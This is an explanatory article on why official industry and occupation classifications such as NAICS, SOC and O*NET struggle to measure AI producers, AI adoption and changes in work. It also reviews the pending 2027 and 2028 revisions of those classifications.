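# Measuring the spread and economic effects of AI when industry and occupation classifications lag behind

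## What are industry and occupation classifications, and what does measuring AI's spread involve?

Industry and occupation classifications are lists of numbered categories that statistical agencies use to sort workplaces and jobs. An industry classification sorts workplaces by what they produce and how. The United States, Canada and Mexico share the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS), the European Union uses NACE, and the worldwide standard is ISIC. An occupation classification sorts jobs by the work people do. The American one is the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), and the worldwide one is ISCO. To publish the number of people working in banking or the average pay of accountants, a government counts or estimates across all the workplaces or jobs with the matching code.

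Governments also use these figures to judge how far artificial intelligence has spread and how it affects jobs and output. Most of the categories are older than generative AI, which writes text or code on request. More fundamentally, a code for banking shows what a workplace produces but not whether anyone there uses AI.

### What receives a code

An industry code normally belongs to an establishment, a single place of business such as a factory, a shop or a bank branch. A firm may own many establishments that do different things. The distinction between firm and establishment affects a large part of the workforce. At the end of 2023, employers that report several worksites separately accounted for 17% of establishments but 45% of employment in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages*, an almost complete count of American jobs.

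NAICS codes have up to six digits. The first two identify one of 20 sectors (52 is finance and insurance), and each further digit narrows the category. Establishments share a code when they have similar inputs, labour skills and production processes, according to Statistics Canada's *Revising the North American Industry Classification (NAICS) Canada 2022 Version 1.0* (2026). The agency warns against applying the system to whole companies, because a single sector code will misrepresent a large company whose activities span several sectors.

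The current Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) has 867 detailed occupations within 23 major groups, and coders assign each job to one of these occupations based on the work performed. For example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification* codes a "coronary care unit staff nurse" as a registered nurse. If a job combines two occupations, the coder picks the one that requires more skill or, if the skill levels are equal, the one that takes more of the worker's time. *Standard Statistical Classifications* (Hoffmann and Chamie, 1999) explains that statisticians assign a person to an industry by linking the person to a job, usually the main one, and then linking the job to an establishment, which has its own industry code. A programmer at a bank is therefore counted under a computer occupation and the finance industry.

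Product codes classify the goods and services that businesses sell. In an example from the Census Bureau's *Economic Census* guidance, households can buy pet food from a grocer, a farm supplier or a vet. These sellers have three different industry codes, but the pet food has the same product code at all three.

### From a code to a published figure

American employers file quarterly unemployment insurance reports with their state. The state gives each establishment a code for its primary activity, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics adds up jobs and wages by industry code across some 12 million establishments. Once a year, the Bureau uses these totals to correct its monthly employment estimates, which come from a much smaller sample.

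To keep the codes current, each year the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the states ask about a third of private businesses with more than three employees what they do. They check establishments in industries that seldom change, such as cemeteries, every six years. A business that changes its line of work can therefore keep an outdated code for several years. If the state knows too little about a workplace, the workplace gets the code 999999, for "unclassified". No central office assigns the codes. The Census Bureau assigns its own, based on the activity that earns an establishment the most revenue, so the two agencies can place the same workplace in different industries.

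Occupation figures depend more on sampling. For its main employer survey of occupations, the Bureau of Labor Statistics samples about 1.1 million establishments over three years. According to the Bureau's *Technical Notes for May 2025 OEWS Estimates*, statisticians model the mix of occupations at each establishment that was not sampled or did not reply, using about ten respondents that resemble it in industry, area, ownership and size. If a bank with an unusually large machine-learning team fell outside the sample, it would be counted as having the staff of an ordinary bank. Large employers are more likely to be selected, which limits this error. But because the survey covers three years, the May 2025 figures still use answers from November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT.

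### One bank in three code systems

A bank might use AI in three ways: it buys a customer-service chatbot from a software company, its own analysts build a model that flags suspicious card payments, and some of its loan officers draft letters with a free AI assistant, perhaps without telling their managers.

The chatbot is the easiest to see in the statistics, mostly on the seller's side. The software company's jobs and revenue are counted under its industry code, and the sale can appear under a product code for software. For the bank, a chatbot subscription is typically an intermediate input, meaning a service it uses up in producing its own services. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) point out in *Making AI Count* that existing surveys tend to group purchases of AI services with other software, and that statistical agencies do not collect the transaction data that would separate them. The bank's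 industry code stays the same. If the bank later employs fewer call-centre agents, the occupation figures will fall without any record of the reason.

The fraud model isn't sold, so product sales statistics don't include it. The people who built it do appear in the occupation figures, probably as data scientists. O*NET OnLine's *Data Scientists* profile, part of the US Labor Department's database of occupations, lists machine learning among their methods, along with data mining and visualisation. The count of data scientists in banking therefore includes both the fraud team and colleagues who chart branch sales and have never trained a model. Combining occupation and industry codes is still informative. According to O*NET OnLine's *Industries* listing, 19% of data scientists work in finance and insurance, compared with 11% in the information sector, which includes software publishers. Looking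 for AI builders only in technology industries would miss many of them.

The free assistant is the hardest of the three to detect because the loan officers' occupation and the branch's industry stay the same, and nobody pays for the tool. Most users of such tools don't pay. Coyle and Poquiz cite 15.5 million paying subscribers to OpenAI's standard plan in 2025 against an estimated 400 million weekly users, which is fewer than one in twenty. Even paid use can be hard to detect when the AI is part of a product the firm already bought, such as Microsoft 365.

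### Four questions about AI's spread

The bank shows that the question "How far has AI spread?" combines at least four questions, each of which needs a different kind of statistic.

| Question | In the bank's case | Statistics that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes AI? | The chatbot's vendor and the bank's own fraud team | Jobs and revenue by industry, sales by product, and occupation counts for in-house teams |
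| Who uses AI? | The bank as a firm, and its loan officers as workers | Surveys that ask firms or workers whether they use it |
| How intensively? | The share of customer queries that the chatbot handles; the hours that staff spend with the assistant | Spending records, usage data, and surveys of tasks and working time |
| With what effect? | Any change in fraud losses, staffing or the cost of service | Output, jobs, pay and productivity of users, compared with those of similar non-users |

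An AI producer is a firm or unit that makes AI models, AI software, or the chips and computing services they need. An AI user applies AI in its own work, whether it bought the system, got it free or built it. The bank is both a producer and a user. Figures on producers are a poor guide to how widely AI is used, because a country with hardly any AI companies can import the technology and use it everywhere, and a boom in chip-making is weak evidence of changes in bank branches.

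The usual measure of AI use is the adoption rate, the share of firms or workers that report any use of AI in a stated period. Industry codes let statisticians sort the answers and compare banks with hospitals, but the codes don't record AI use, so someone has to ask firms or workers about it. The results also depend on who answers. A manager filling in a form for the bank will report the chatbot but may not know about the loan officers' assistant, which only a survey of workers would pick up.

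Adoption is also distinct from intensity of use. The bank counts as one adopter whether two analysts use AI on Fridays or every branch relies on it all day, so an adoption rate near 100% could still include very light use. Coyle and Poquiz find that surveys typically record whether a firm has adopted AI but not the value or type of AI services it uses. Without that information, economists cannot estimate how much AI is used to produce a given amount of banking.

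Effects are the hardest to measure because they are differences from what would have happened without AI. If banks that use AI grow faster than banks that don't, they may simply have been better run already. Standard economic tables do little to separate these explanations. Coyle and Poquiz compare AI to the steam engine. If anyone had kept tables of what industries bought and sold at the time, they would have shown more engines and more cotton, but not the factory system that connected the two. Finding that system would have required counting factories and urban textile workers. Efficiency gains from AI are similarly hard to identify, because many of them will end up in total factor productivity. This is the growth in output left over after subtracting the growth of measured inputs, so it can't be used on its own to determine what caused that growth.

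### Why the codes lag behind

Part of the delay is administrative, but more of it comes from the purpose of classifications. The United Nations Statistics Division's *Best Practice Guidelines for Developing International Statistical Classifications* (2022) define a classification as a set of "discrete, exhaustive and mutually exclusive categories". These requirements are reasonable, but each makes a new technology harder to find.

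Because the classifications are exhaustive, every job and workplace must be assigned to a category. A new kind of work goes into the nearest existing category or a residual one. In the SOC, residual occupations have "All Other" in their titles and codes ending in 9. People doing the new work are therefore counted in the total from the start, but they can't be identified separately.

Mutually exclusive categories give each unit one code at each level, so adding up the categories counts no unit twice. But the codes then leave out secondary activities, so a bank that also builds AI is counted only as a bank. The United Nations Statistics Division exempts "analytical" classifications, in which an item may appear under several headings, but these are often not meant for collecting or publishing official statistics.

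A category must also be large and distinct enough for surveys to detect it and for agencies to publish data on it without exposing individual businesses. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that a small occupation concentrated in a few industries or places may be measurable when a larger one scattered across the economy is not, which is a problem for AI work that is spread across many industries. The Bureau also wants proposals for new occupations to include evidence of how many people do the work, but official surveys cannot count an occupation that has no code, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Statistics Canada does not accept an industry's perceived importance or visibility as grounds for a change.

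Changing a classification also makes figures harder to compare over time. Bank employment today can be compared with bank employment in 2010 only if "bank" has meant much the same thing throughout. Agencies therefore save up changes for periodic revisions. Hoffmann and Chamie advised fully reviewing international classifications only every 15 to 20 years, unless there was compelling evidence for an earlier review. NAICS has a five-year cycle, with the next edition due in 2027. The SOC has had editions in 1977, 1980, 2000, 2010 and 2018, and as of 2024 another was planned for 2028. Statistical programmes can then take years to adopt a new edition. The Census Bureau expects to finish moving most of its programmes to the 2022 industry codes by the end of 2027, and one of its five-yearly surveys will not adopt them until 2030.

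Faster revisions would help measure new AI companies and jobs, which can in principle have their own categories, but they would not help measure AI use. Coyle and Poquiz class AI as a general-purpose technology, which alters work across the whole economy, as steam and electricity did. An industry called "businesses that use AI" would include banks, hospitals and farms, which share no production process and already belong to other industries. Product codes are more flexible because businesses in any industry can sell the same product, but they also work less well once AI is a feature of ordinary office software.

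Retailing offers a precedent. NAICS used to have a separate subsector for retailers without stores, including online sellers. The 2022 edition eliminated it and grouped those businesses with stores that sell the same goods, according to the Census Bureau. Separating online retailers from others is of little use once most stores also sell online.

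## Which industry codes hold the firms that make AI?

NAICS has no code for AI. The businesses that make it fall into manufacturing, wholesale trade, information and professional services. Teams that build AI for their own employer take the code of their workplace. In each case, AI producers share a code with businesses that have little or nothing to do with AI. The table lists the 2022 NAICS codes.

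| AI producer | Code | What else the code contains |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | 334413, semiconductor and related device manufacturing | Solar cells, LEDs, and chips for cars and phones |
| Chip designer without a factory | No single code; often wholesale trade | Distributors of all kinds of goods |
| Server maker | 334111, electronic computer manufacturing | Laptops and desktop computers |
| Data centre or cloud operator | 518210, computing infrastructure providers, data processing, web hosting and related services | Small website hosts, data-entry firms |
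| Model developer | No explicit code; 513210, 541715 and 518210 are all candidates | Depends on the code |
| Software publisher | 513210, software publishers | Video games, accounting packages |
| Custom programmer | 541511, custom computer programming services | Website builders, one-off business programs |
| In-house team | Code of the workplace, such as 522110, commercial banking | Everyone else who works there |

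### From chips to in-house teams

Chip plants are the simplest case. NAICS groups workplaces by how they produce, and a factory that makes processors for training AI uses much the same machines, materials and skills as one that makes processors for phones. Both therefore belong in the same industry, even if their customers differ.

Nvidia, the main supplier of AI processors, is harder to classify because it designs its chips and pays other companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. American statisticians have often counted such "factoryless" producers as wholesalers, since they sell goods that someone else made. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that approves the codes, planned to move them into manufacturing but suspended the plan in 2014. Sales of American-designed AI chips can therefore surge while the figures for American semiconductor manufacturing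 barely change.

Industry code 518210 covers the data centres of cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet, as well as offices that type up paper records for clients. A data centre gets one code even if its operator rents machines there to both an AI developer and a supermarket chain. Employment in 518210 is a poor guide to activity because a data centre needs few staff relative to its cost, so a large increase in AI computing could add very few jobs.

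No NAICS code clearly fits companies that develop AI models. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do research, sell subscriptions, and charge other businesses for access to their models based on usage. An office that mainly does research fits 541715, which covers the physical, engineering and life sciences and so also includes crop scientists and aircraft engineers. Selling subscriptions suggests software publishing, while metered access resembles the computing services in 518210. Commenters on the next edition of NAICS have raised the problem with OMB. In July 2026, Targeted News Service listed a letter from the Center for Business and Public Policy asking OMB to separate large-scale computing infrastructure and clarify where AI model development belongs.

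Whether a firm is classed as a software publisher or a custom programmer depends more on how it sells software than on how it works. A company that adapts a language model to write discharge notes for one hospital is doing custom programming, which falls in the professional services sector. If it then sells the same program to fifty hospitals, it becomes a software publisher in the information sector, perhaps with the same engineers doing similar work. An analyst who looked only at the information sector would mistake it for a new AI company.

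In-house teams are counted in their employer's industry and not shown separately, as happened with the bank's fraud team. Their classification also depends on where they work, because NAICS normally codes a separate support site by its own activity. If the bank moved its modellers to their own office, their jobs could be reclassified from finance to computer services without any change in the work.

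### One company under many codes

Alphabet, Google's parent, works on AI at nearly every stage of this chain. Agencies keep the codes of individual businesses confidential, but the published definitions suggest how agencies would divide Alphabet among industry codes.

Google's search engine fits industry code 519290. According to the list of changes kept by Ask Kodiak, the 2022 edition put web search portals under that code, in the same industry group as libraries and archives. YouTube fits 516210. The definition in Item's *Media Streaming Distribution Services, Social Networks, and Other Media Networks and Content* groups streaming services and social networks with cable television networks and suppliers of news reports. Google's cloud data centres belong in 518210, its office software in 513210, and its subsidiary Waymo's driverless cars in 485310, the code for taxi and ridesharing services.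 Head-office staff may fall under 551114, the code for managing offices.

Work on Gemini, Google's main AI model, would be spread over several industry codes. Researchers develop it in one place, it runs in data centres elsewhere, and people use it through search and office software. If the researchers share a campus with a larger search business, the campus gets the code for search.

Some statistics avoid this division by giving the whole company a single code, but then the taxi depot gets the same code as the search engine. Statistics Canada warns that company and establishment figures are distributed differently across industries and are not directly comparable. It recommends classifying companies at the broader levels of NAICS, since more of a company's activity is likely to fall within one sector than within one detailed industry. This has a drawback for measuring AI, because at the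 sector level a model developer is in the same category as newspapers and film studios.

### When two agencies disagree

The Bureau of Labor Statistics codes a workplace by the main activity its employer reports to the state, while the Census Bureau codes it by revenue, so the two agencies can give the same workplace different industry codes.

This difference is especially likely to affect AI developers because most of their staff may not do the work that customers pay for. Suppose an office has 70 people doing research and 30 running a subscription service that earns all its revenue. The office might describe itself to the state as a research laboratory and report revenue to the Census Bureau as a software publisher. Its jobs would then appear under 541715 and its revenue under 513210. Dividing Census revenue by Bureau of Labor Statistics employment would overstate revenue per worker in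 software publishing and understate it in research.

Sharing the codes would reduce such mismatches. The Bureau of Labor Statistics supplies industry codes to the Census Bureau, but the Census Bureau cannot freely share its own in return, because its register of businesses contains federal tax information that the law does not let it pass on.

The agencies also change editions at different times. The Bureau of Labor Statistics moved its quarterly count of jobs to the 2022 codes starting with the figures for early 2022, while some Census programmes still use the 2017 codes. This matters for the information sector, which the 2022 edition rearranged. According to the Census Bureau (2024), that edition put all newspaper publishers in one industry, whether they print or publish online, and combined broadcasters with parts of "other information services" in a new subsector. Until both agencies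 use the same edition, a gap between their figures for an information industry may reflect only a difference in how they define that industry.

### How a new code comes about

On the American side of the five-yearly review, OMB acts on the advice of the Economic Classification Policy Committee, an interagency group. The current review opened on 20 December 2024 with a call for proposals in the Federal Register, *Statistical Policy Directive No. 8 North American Industry Classification System (NAICS)* (2024), with responses due by 18 February 2025. The notice invited proposals for new and emerging industries but ruled out opening the entire structure to substantial change.

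Anyone proposing a new industry code must describe the industry's activities, production process, specialised skills and any equipment or materials specific to it, and show that these are clearly distinct from those of existing industries. The committee also considers the industry's size, whether agencies can identify its members as part of their normal work, and whether there is money for the change. It may decide that a product code, like the one for pet food, would work better.

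Proposals that affect the shared part of the system then go to the other two countries. Statistics Canada's *What We Heard Report, North American Industry Classification System (NAICS) Canada 2027* explains that all three must approve changes to the first five digits, while each country decides its own six-digit industries. In the United States, the committee publishes its recommendations for another round of comment, and OMB makes the final decision.

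The 2022 edition shows how long this takes. The Federal Register (2021) published the recommendations on 2 July 2021, with 45 days for comment. OMB published its decision on 21 December, eleven days before the new codes took effect and eleven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Census Bureau first used the codes in its 2022 Economic Census, a survey of businesses held every five years. Most of its other programmes will have adopted them by the end of 2027, when the 2027 edition will have been in force for a year. The bureau will also recalculate older figures using the new codes where it can, so that analysts can follow an industry across the change.

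Generative AI therefore missed one edition by less than a year, and the next edition was its first chance at a code.

### What the 2027 edition changes

In Canada, someone raised the need to review subsector 518 because data centres were changing quickly and playing a growing part in AI, cloud computing and edge computing (processing data close to where it arises). Statistics Canada deferred the review beyond 2027 and put it on the research agenda for the following revision, due in 2032 on the usual cycle. It explained that the three countries had not discussed the topic at their meetings, research on the Canadian situation was only beginning, and any specific change would need more consultation than the remaining time allowed.

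The need for three-country agreement only partly explains the delay. Canada could have split 518 at the sixth digit by itself, much as it is adding other national industries, but it lacked the research to decide where to split it. Statistics Canada had also received other proposals about computing. One set asked for examples showing where data centres belong, and another asked to divide the professional services sector, which has a single three-digit subsector for everything from law to computer programming. The agency's summary of the 2027 changes lists 29 wording amendments in the information sector and 13 in professional services, but no structural changes in either.

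The same edition does add industries for electric vehicle batteries, solar and wind power, power storage and short-term rentals. Most of these have recognisable premises and an output that is easy to name, such as batteries, whereas an office that develops AI may also publish software, run a search engine and do contract research.

The American recommendations appeared in July 2026 under docket USBC-2026-0133, with comments due by 12 August. They propose no merger or split in any of the codes where model developers, cloud operators or programmers are most likely to be. This emerges from the U.S. Women's Chamber of Commerce's *Take Action*, which lists the 48 industries that OMB would merge or split because small-business contracting rules depend on the codes. The parts of the list closest to AI are these:

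| Part of NAICS | Proposed merger or split |
|---|---|
| Computing infrastructure (518) | None |
| Software publishers (5132) | None |
| Computer systems design and custom programming (5415) | None |
| Scientific research and development (5417) | None |
| Streaming, social networks and other media networks (516210) | Split into new codes |
| Computers, storage devices, and terminals and other peripherals (334111, 334112, 334118) | Merged into a broader code or codes |
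| Communications equipment (334210, 334220, 334290) | Merged into a broader code or codes |

For AI hardware, the proposal would mean less detail. The three computer codes are the only American industries within 33411, computer and peripheral equipment manufacturing, so merging them would most naturally produce a single industry for the whole group. Server factories already share a code with laptop makers, and they would then also share one with makers of printers and disk drives. Splitting 516210 may help people who study social media, but it would not help identify model developers.

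The Chamber's list leaves out some kinds of change. MacIntyre (2026), in *Auto Care Association Regulatory Update*, reports that OMB also wants to drop the word "gasoline" from the title of an engine-making industry, which is not on the list. OMB could likewise amend the description of a computing or research code to specify where model development belongs, without splitting the code. This would make coding more consistent, but the published totals would still combine AI with everything else in the code.

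The recommendations are not binding until OMB issues its decision. In 2021, OMB did so about four months after comments closed. A similar interval this time would put the decision in mid-December 2026, shortly before the edition is due to take effect.

### The international codes draw the line elsewhere

The United Nations approved the fifth revision of the worldwide standard, ISIC Rev. 5, in 2023. The European Union's version, NACE Rev. 2.1, applies from 2025. It follows ISIC at the broad levels and adds detail at the lower ones. Neither has a category for AI. Statistics Canada, which consulted the new ISIC in its own review, names intermediation services, cryptocurrency, electricity and telecommunications among the areas it changed.

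Both systems did reorganise the information industries. They divided the former information and communication section in two, so that publishing and broadcasting are now in section J, and telecommunications, computer programming and computing infrastructure are in section K. NAICS groups the same businesses differently:

| Activity | NAICS 2022 | ISIC Rev. 5 and NACE Rev. 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing software | Information (51) | Section J, division 58 |
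| Running data centres and cloud services | Information (51) | Section K, division 63 |
| Writing software to order | Professional services (54) | Section K, division 62 |
| Making chips and computers | Manufacturing (31–33) | Section C, division 26 |

North America puts cloud operators in the same sector as software publishers and custom programmers in another, while Europe groups cloud operators with custom programmers and puts publishers elsewhere. If analysts compare the American "information sector" with Europe's section K, only the European figures therefore include custom programmers. Analysts can avoid this by adding up the detailed codes, provided the agencies publish figures at that level. OMB describes NAICS 2022 as extensively comparable with ISIC Rev. 5.

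NACE is more detailed than NAICS in one relevant place, because it separates video game publishers from other software publishers. This removes a large group with different economics from the code that likely contains many AI companies. NACE does not help isolate data centres, because division 63 groups computing infrastructure, data processing and hosting together.

### A code for AI, or a label for the firms that make it

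The case for a new code is strongest for data centres. A large computing campus uses a lot of electricity and expensive processors but employs few people, while a data-entry firm needs desks and typists. Separating the two would follow NAICS's rule of grouping similar production processes, and nobody would have to define AI. The new industry, "large-scale computing infrastructure", would still include computing for banks and retailers, but it would give economists a much cleaner measure of the activity that AI developers depend on.

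A code for model development is more doubtful. Training a large model is a distinctive process that uses specialised researchers and enormous amounts of computing. But only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, and several of them do so within much larger businesses. If one or two firms accounted for most of an industry's revenue, agencies would have to withhold figures to protect those firms' confidentiality, especially for individual states. A looser definition that included any firm building AI software would solve that problem but create another, because a growing share of software publishers would qualify.

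A loosely defined category such as "AI software" could stop identifying a distinct kind of business, as "internet publishing" did once most publishers were online. The 2022 edition of NAICS, which merged online retailers with stores, also stopped using the internet to distinguish industries in wholesale trade and information, according to a summary presented to UNCEISC (2022), the United Nations' expert committee on classifications. OMB described the change as reducing the emphasis on delivery method. This precedent applies less to a narrow code for training models, because training is a method of production and the internet was a means of delivery.

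The alternative is to keep the existing industries and label firms with other evidence. The economist Julia Lane and her colleagues have developed one such method, called "industries of ideas", based on the view that new technology spreads largely through people who know how to build it. Researchers start with research grants in a field such as AI and use university payroll records to identify the professors, students and technicians those grants paid. They then match these people to wage records to find their later employers. Those employers form the "industry", whatever their NAICS codes. A bank that hires a dozen machine-learning graduates would be in the same industry as a software company that does the same.

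Unlike an industry code, this method can find AI producers in any sector, and researchers can update it when new wage records arrive instead of waiting five years. They can also use it to identify firms that hired AI researchers in 2015, before people thought of those firms as an industry.

But grants have paid only some of the people who build AI. The method misses engineers who learned at work or trained abroad, and most of the research that companies finance themselves. It may also include firms that hired an AI graduate to do something else. Most states' wage records name the employer but not the worksite, so the method usually labels a whole firm. If a bank with 50,000 employees gets the label because of a team of 40, counting its entire workforce would greatly overstate "AI industry" employment. The label is better suited to comparing firms that hire AI researchers with similar firms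 that don't.

Labels based on products or patents have different gaps. Product codes record what firms sell, so they could separate a software publisher's AI revenue from the rest if the firm's accounts allow it. They would still miss the bank's fraud model, which the bank doesn't sell. Patents could show some in-house work, but applications normally stay secret for 18 months, and many AI developers publish their methods openly or keep them as trade secrets. A firm may also patent an AI method that it never uses.

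Industry codes prevent double counting in industry totals, while labels can show that the same bank belongs to both finance and AI. A sensible approach is to split computing infrastructure within NAICS, state in the published definitions where model developers belong, and use labels for AI production inside other industries. Satellite accounts, which gather one theme's activity from across the economy, could then draw on both codes and labels. The first two steps require OMB and its partners, and the next regular opportunity after 2027 is the 2032 edition. If agencies adopted that edition as slowly as the Census Bureau is adopting the 2022 codes, the last of the new figures would arrive around 2037. Researchers can start on the labels now, using existing wage and payroll records.

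## Can occupation codes show who builds AI and how work is changing?

Occupation codes should be better than industry codes at identifying the people who build AI, because a machine-learning engineer who moves from a software company to a bank keeps the same occupation. But the current SOC, which the Office of Management and Budget (2017) finalized five years before ChatGPT, has no occupation for building AI, so AI builders are spread over several broader categories. New codes could fix that, but they would not show how work changes within an occupation. A reporter or a lecturer can keep the same title and code while AI takes over much of the work.

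### Where the AI builders are

These are the 2018 codes in which most AI builders are likely to fall:

| SOC code | AI builders it may contain | What else it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 15-2051, data scientists | People who train models on a firm's data | Analysts who mainly chart and report data |
| 15-1221, computer and information research scientists | Researchers who invent new kinds of model or ways to train them | Researchers in every other area of computing |
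| 15-1252, software developers | Machine-learning engineers who build and run AI systems | Developers of games, payroll programs and phone apps |
| 15-1299, computer occupations, all other | Specialists who fit none of the above | Systems architects, digital forensics analysts |
| Major group 11, management | Heads of AI who mainly plan and direct | Managers of everything else |

The code for data scientists comes closest to describing AI work. Its definition, as republished on the website World Of Taxonomy, mentions machine learning and natural language processing, while the definition of computer and information research scientists doesn't mention AI. Qualifications don't separate the two occupations, since the site's pages *Computer and Information Research Scientists* and *15-2051 Data Scientists* both list degrees in artificial intelligence.

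Machine-learning engineers are harder to classify because they write software, analyse data and sometimes invent methods. The rule of choosing the more skilled occupation is hard to apply when the people assigning codes know little about the job. Household surveys ask only for an occupation and a very brief description of the main duties, and according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, those assigning codes usually can't ask the respondent follow-up questions. They often can in business surveys. The same engineer could therefore be classified as a software developer in one source and a data scientist in another.

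Other people who build AI have a different main job. Coyle and Poquiz note that AI roles often combine software skills with knowledge of a particular field and form part of a broader function. A radiologist who spends one day a week helping to train a model on scans still counts as a radiologist in the statistics.

Adding up the official figures therefore doesn't give the size of the AI workforce. Singulariki's *Data Scientists vs Computer and Information Research Scientists*, which republishes government data, lists 233,440 data scientists and 38,480 research scientists in the United States, or about 272,000 together. That total could be higher or lower than the number of AI builders, because it includes data scientists who never train a model and leaves out machine-learning engineers whose employers report them as software developers.

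Attempts to work around outdated occupation codes depend heavily on their assumptions. The AI Work Index, a website that scores jobs, constructs a "machine-learning engineer" category from research scientists (40%), software developers (40%) and database administrators (20%), and reports that it employs 646,000 people. Since there are fewer than 40,000 research scientists, nearly all of these people must be developers or database administrators, and many of them have probably never built an AI system. The category also omits data scientists.

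### Why "prompt engineer" may not get a code

The SOC Policy Committee, made up of federal agencies, reviews proposals for new occupations and advises OMB. Each SOC definition opens with duties that everyone in the occupation performs, and a proposal must first show that these differ enough from the duties of existing occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics or the Census Bureau must also be able to collect and publish data on the occupation. An occupation needs no minimum number of workers, but having them scattered across many industries counts against it. The committee also tries to preserve comparisons over time, so it wants new occupations that analysts can easily match to the old codes. It disregards how important the workers seem and how many people write in to support them.

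"Prompt engineer", a title for someone who writes and tests instructions for AI models, does not easily meet any of these criteria. One prompt engineer may write code that sends instructions to a model automatically, while another may work on advertising copy. If writing prompts is the only duty they have in common, many software developers, marketers and lawyers do it too. Prompt engineers work in many industries, and the short job descriptions in household surveys may not distinguish them from other people who work with AI. A new code would also draw them from several existing occupations, which would complicate comparisons with earlier years.

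"Machine-learning engineer" has a better case for being classed as a separate occupation, because training and running models is a more distinct kind of work. But it is hard to separate from neighbouring occupations. Lightcast, which collects job advertisements, lists data scientists, machine-learning engineers, machine-learning data scientists, machine-learning software engineers and artificial intelligence engineers as the titles most closely related to "applied scientist". An employer could plausibly advertise one vacancy under several of these titles.

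The Federation of American Scientists' *Unlocking The Future Of Work by Updating Federal Job Classifications* argues for adding emerging roles such as "Large Language Model Engineers" so that governments can plan training and track demand. Governments do need this information, but a title tied to one type of model could become outdated before the classification is next revised. A broader occupation for people who develop and train AI models would last longer and be easier to detect in surveys.

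### The 2028 edition

The current review opened on 12 June 2024 with the Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive No. 10 Standard Occupational Classification (SOC)* (2024), which gave the public two months to comment. OMB intended to finish the revision by the beginning of 2027, for first use in reference year 2028. It proposed to keep the classification principles, the coding rules and the 23 major groups unchanged. OMB asked specifically about care workers, emergency call handlers and production workers, but not about AI work, although commenters could propose any occupation.

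A second notice is supposed to set out the committee's proposed changes. In its *2028 SOC Revision*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the committee to work on its recommendations through 2025 and lists the date of the second notice as "TBD". In April 2026, the Bureau's *Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) System Update* still described the committee as reviewing the first round of comments. No second notice appears to have come out by early December 2026, so there is no official proposal on AI occupations yet.

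The original deadline no longer looks achievable. Even if the second notice appeared immediately, another two-month comment period would run into February 2027, and the committee would then have to review the comments. The Bureau's background guide gives spring 2027 as the date for the final structure, which is still possible but leaves little time.

After 2028, OMB plans to consider revisions only every ten years, so an AI occupation left out of this edition could wait a decade for its own code. In the meantime, the committee can place new occupations within the existing structure and update its lists of job titles, as the Federal Register (2009) explained when an earlier edition came out. This would help coders classify machine-learning engineers consistently, but it would not produce a separate count of them. Even an occupation that gets a code in 2028 will take time to appear fully in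 the figures. Each estimate from the Bureau's main employer survey combines three years of answers, so the estimates could not be based entirely on the new codes until about 2030 or 2031.

The current worldwide classification, ISCO-08, dates from 2008 and is older than the SOC. It has 436 detailed groups, about half as many as the SOC, and none is specifically for data scientists. The International Labour Organization is revising it, and the next International Conference of Labour Statisticians, due in 2028, is the natural time to adopt a successor. Countries would then have to move their own surveys to the new codes, so international comparisons of AI occupations will probably lag behind American figures.

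China updates its list of occupations more often. China Daily's *China set to unveil 12 new occupations* (2026) reported a batch of additions in July, and China Daily's *China's latest job classification update highlights digital and green professions* (2026) followed in September. Frequent additions give new kinds of work an official name sooner, but each one can break a statistical series if it moves workers out of an existing category.

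### A newsroom where the codes stay the same

Better occupation codes for people who build AI would show little about how AI changes everyone else's work. Coyle and Poquiz give the example of a news organisation that starts using AI to draft routine articles. It needs fewer reporters to write and relies more on editors to select, correct and fact-check the drafts.

Suppose a newspaper goes from 40 reporters and 10 editors to 20 reporters and 15 editors. The occupation code that Coyle and Poquiz use, 249202, covers both journalists and newspaper editors, so the count would fall from 50 to 35. The American SOC has separate codes for reporters and editors, so it would show 20 fewer reporters and five more editors.

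Neither count would show that AI had drafted the articles, because a newspaper that lost half its advertising might also cut reporters and produce much the same figures. The counts also would not show how the remaining 20 reporters spend their day. If they now mostly check AI drafts, the newspaper may still list them as reporters, and the statistics would then miss the change. A coder who looked closely at their duties might instead move some of them to the editors' code, which would raise the number of editors even though the newspaper had hired none.

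Pay figures need similar care. If the newspaper lays off its junior reporters first, average pay for reporters will rise even if nobody gets a raise. The three-year employer survey would also make a sudden cut look gradual.

In some workplaces, employment may not change. Coyle and Poquiz also describe universities where AI marks exams and lecturers only do a final review. Such a university could employ the same number of lecturers under the same occupation code, even though they now spend many of their hours on other work.

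### How old the task lists are

To see such changes, statisticians need to know what people in each occupation do. The main American source is the Labor Department's O\*NET database. According to *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), version 30.2 has 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs, or about 20 tasks per occupation. Researchers use these lists to build exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist.

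The task lists come from surveys of workers, from experts on an occupation, or from analysts. O*NET's *Task Statements* file gives the source and date of each task, how many workers provided information on it, and whether it is "core" or "supplemental", so readers can check how old the information is. Some of it dates from 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, or earlier. O*NET OnLine's tasks for plumbers come from data collected from workers in 2022. Experts supplied the tasks for loss prevention managers, who try to reduce theft from shops, in 2019. For data scientists, version 27.2 of O*NET still used a list that analysts wrote in 2020.

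O\*NET updates the parts of an entry separately, so an entry can look more current than it is. For loss prevention managers, O\*NET OnLine lists job titles and software skills from 2026 alongside tasks from 2019. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, criticise the database for its infrequent updates and small samples.

To test how much the standard task lists leave out, Wang, Haupt and colleagues (2026), in *TaskNet*, interviewed workers about their daily duties and used software to combine the answers into new lists. *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports the project's main results. In six occupations, 132 interviews produced 2,726 reports of tasks, which the researchers condensed into 202 statements. Of these, 79 had no counterpart in O\*NET and 58 refined an existing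 description. Among tasks reported by workers whose interviews were not used to build the new list, that list covered 89% and O\*NET covered 79%.

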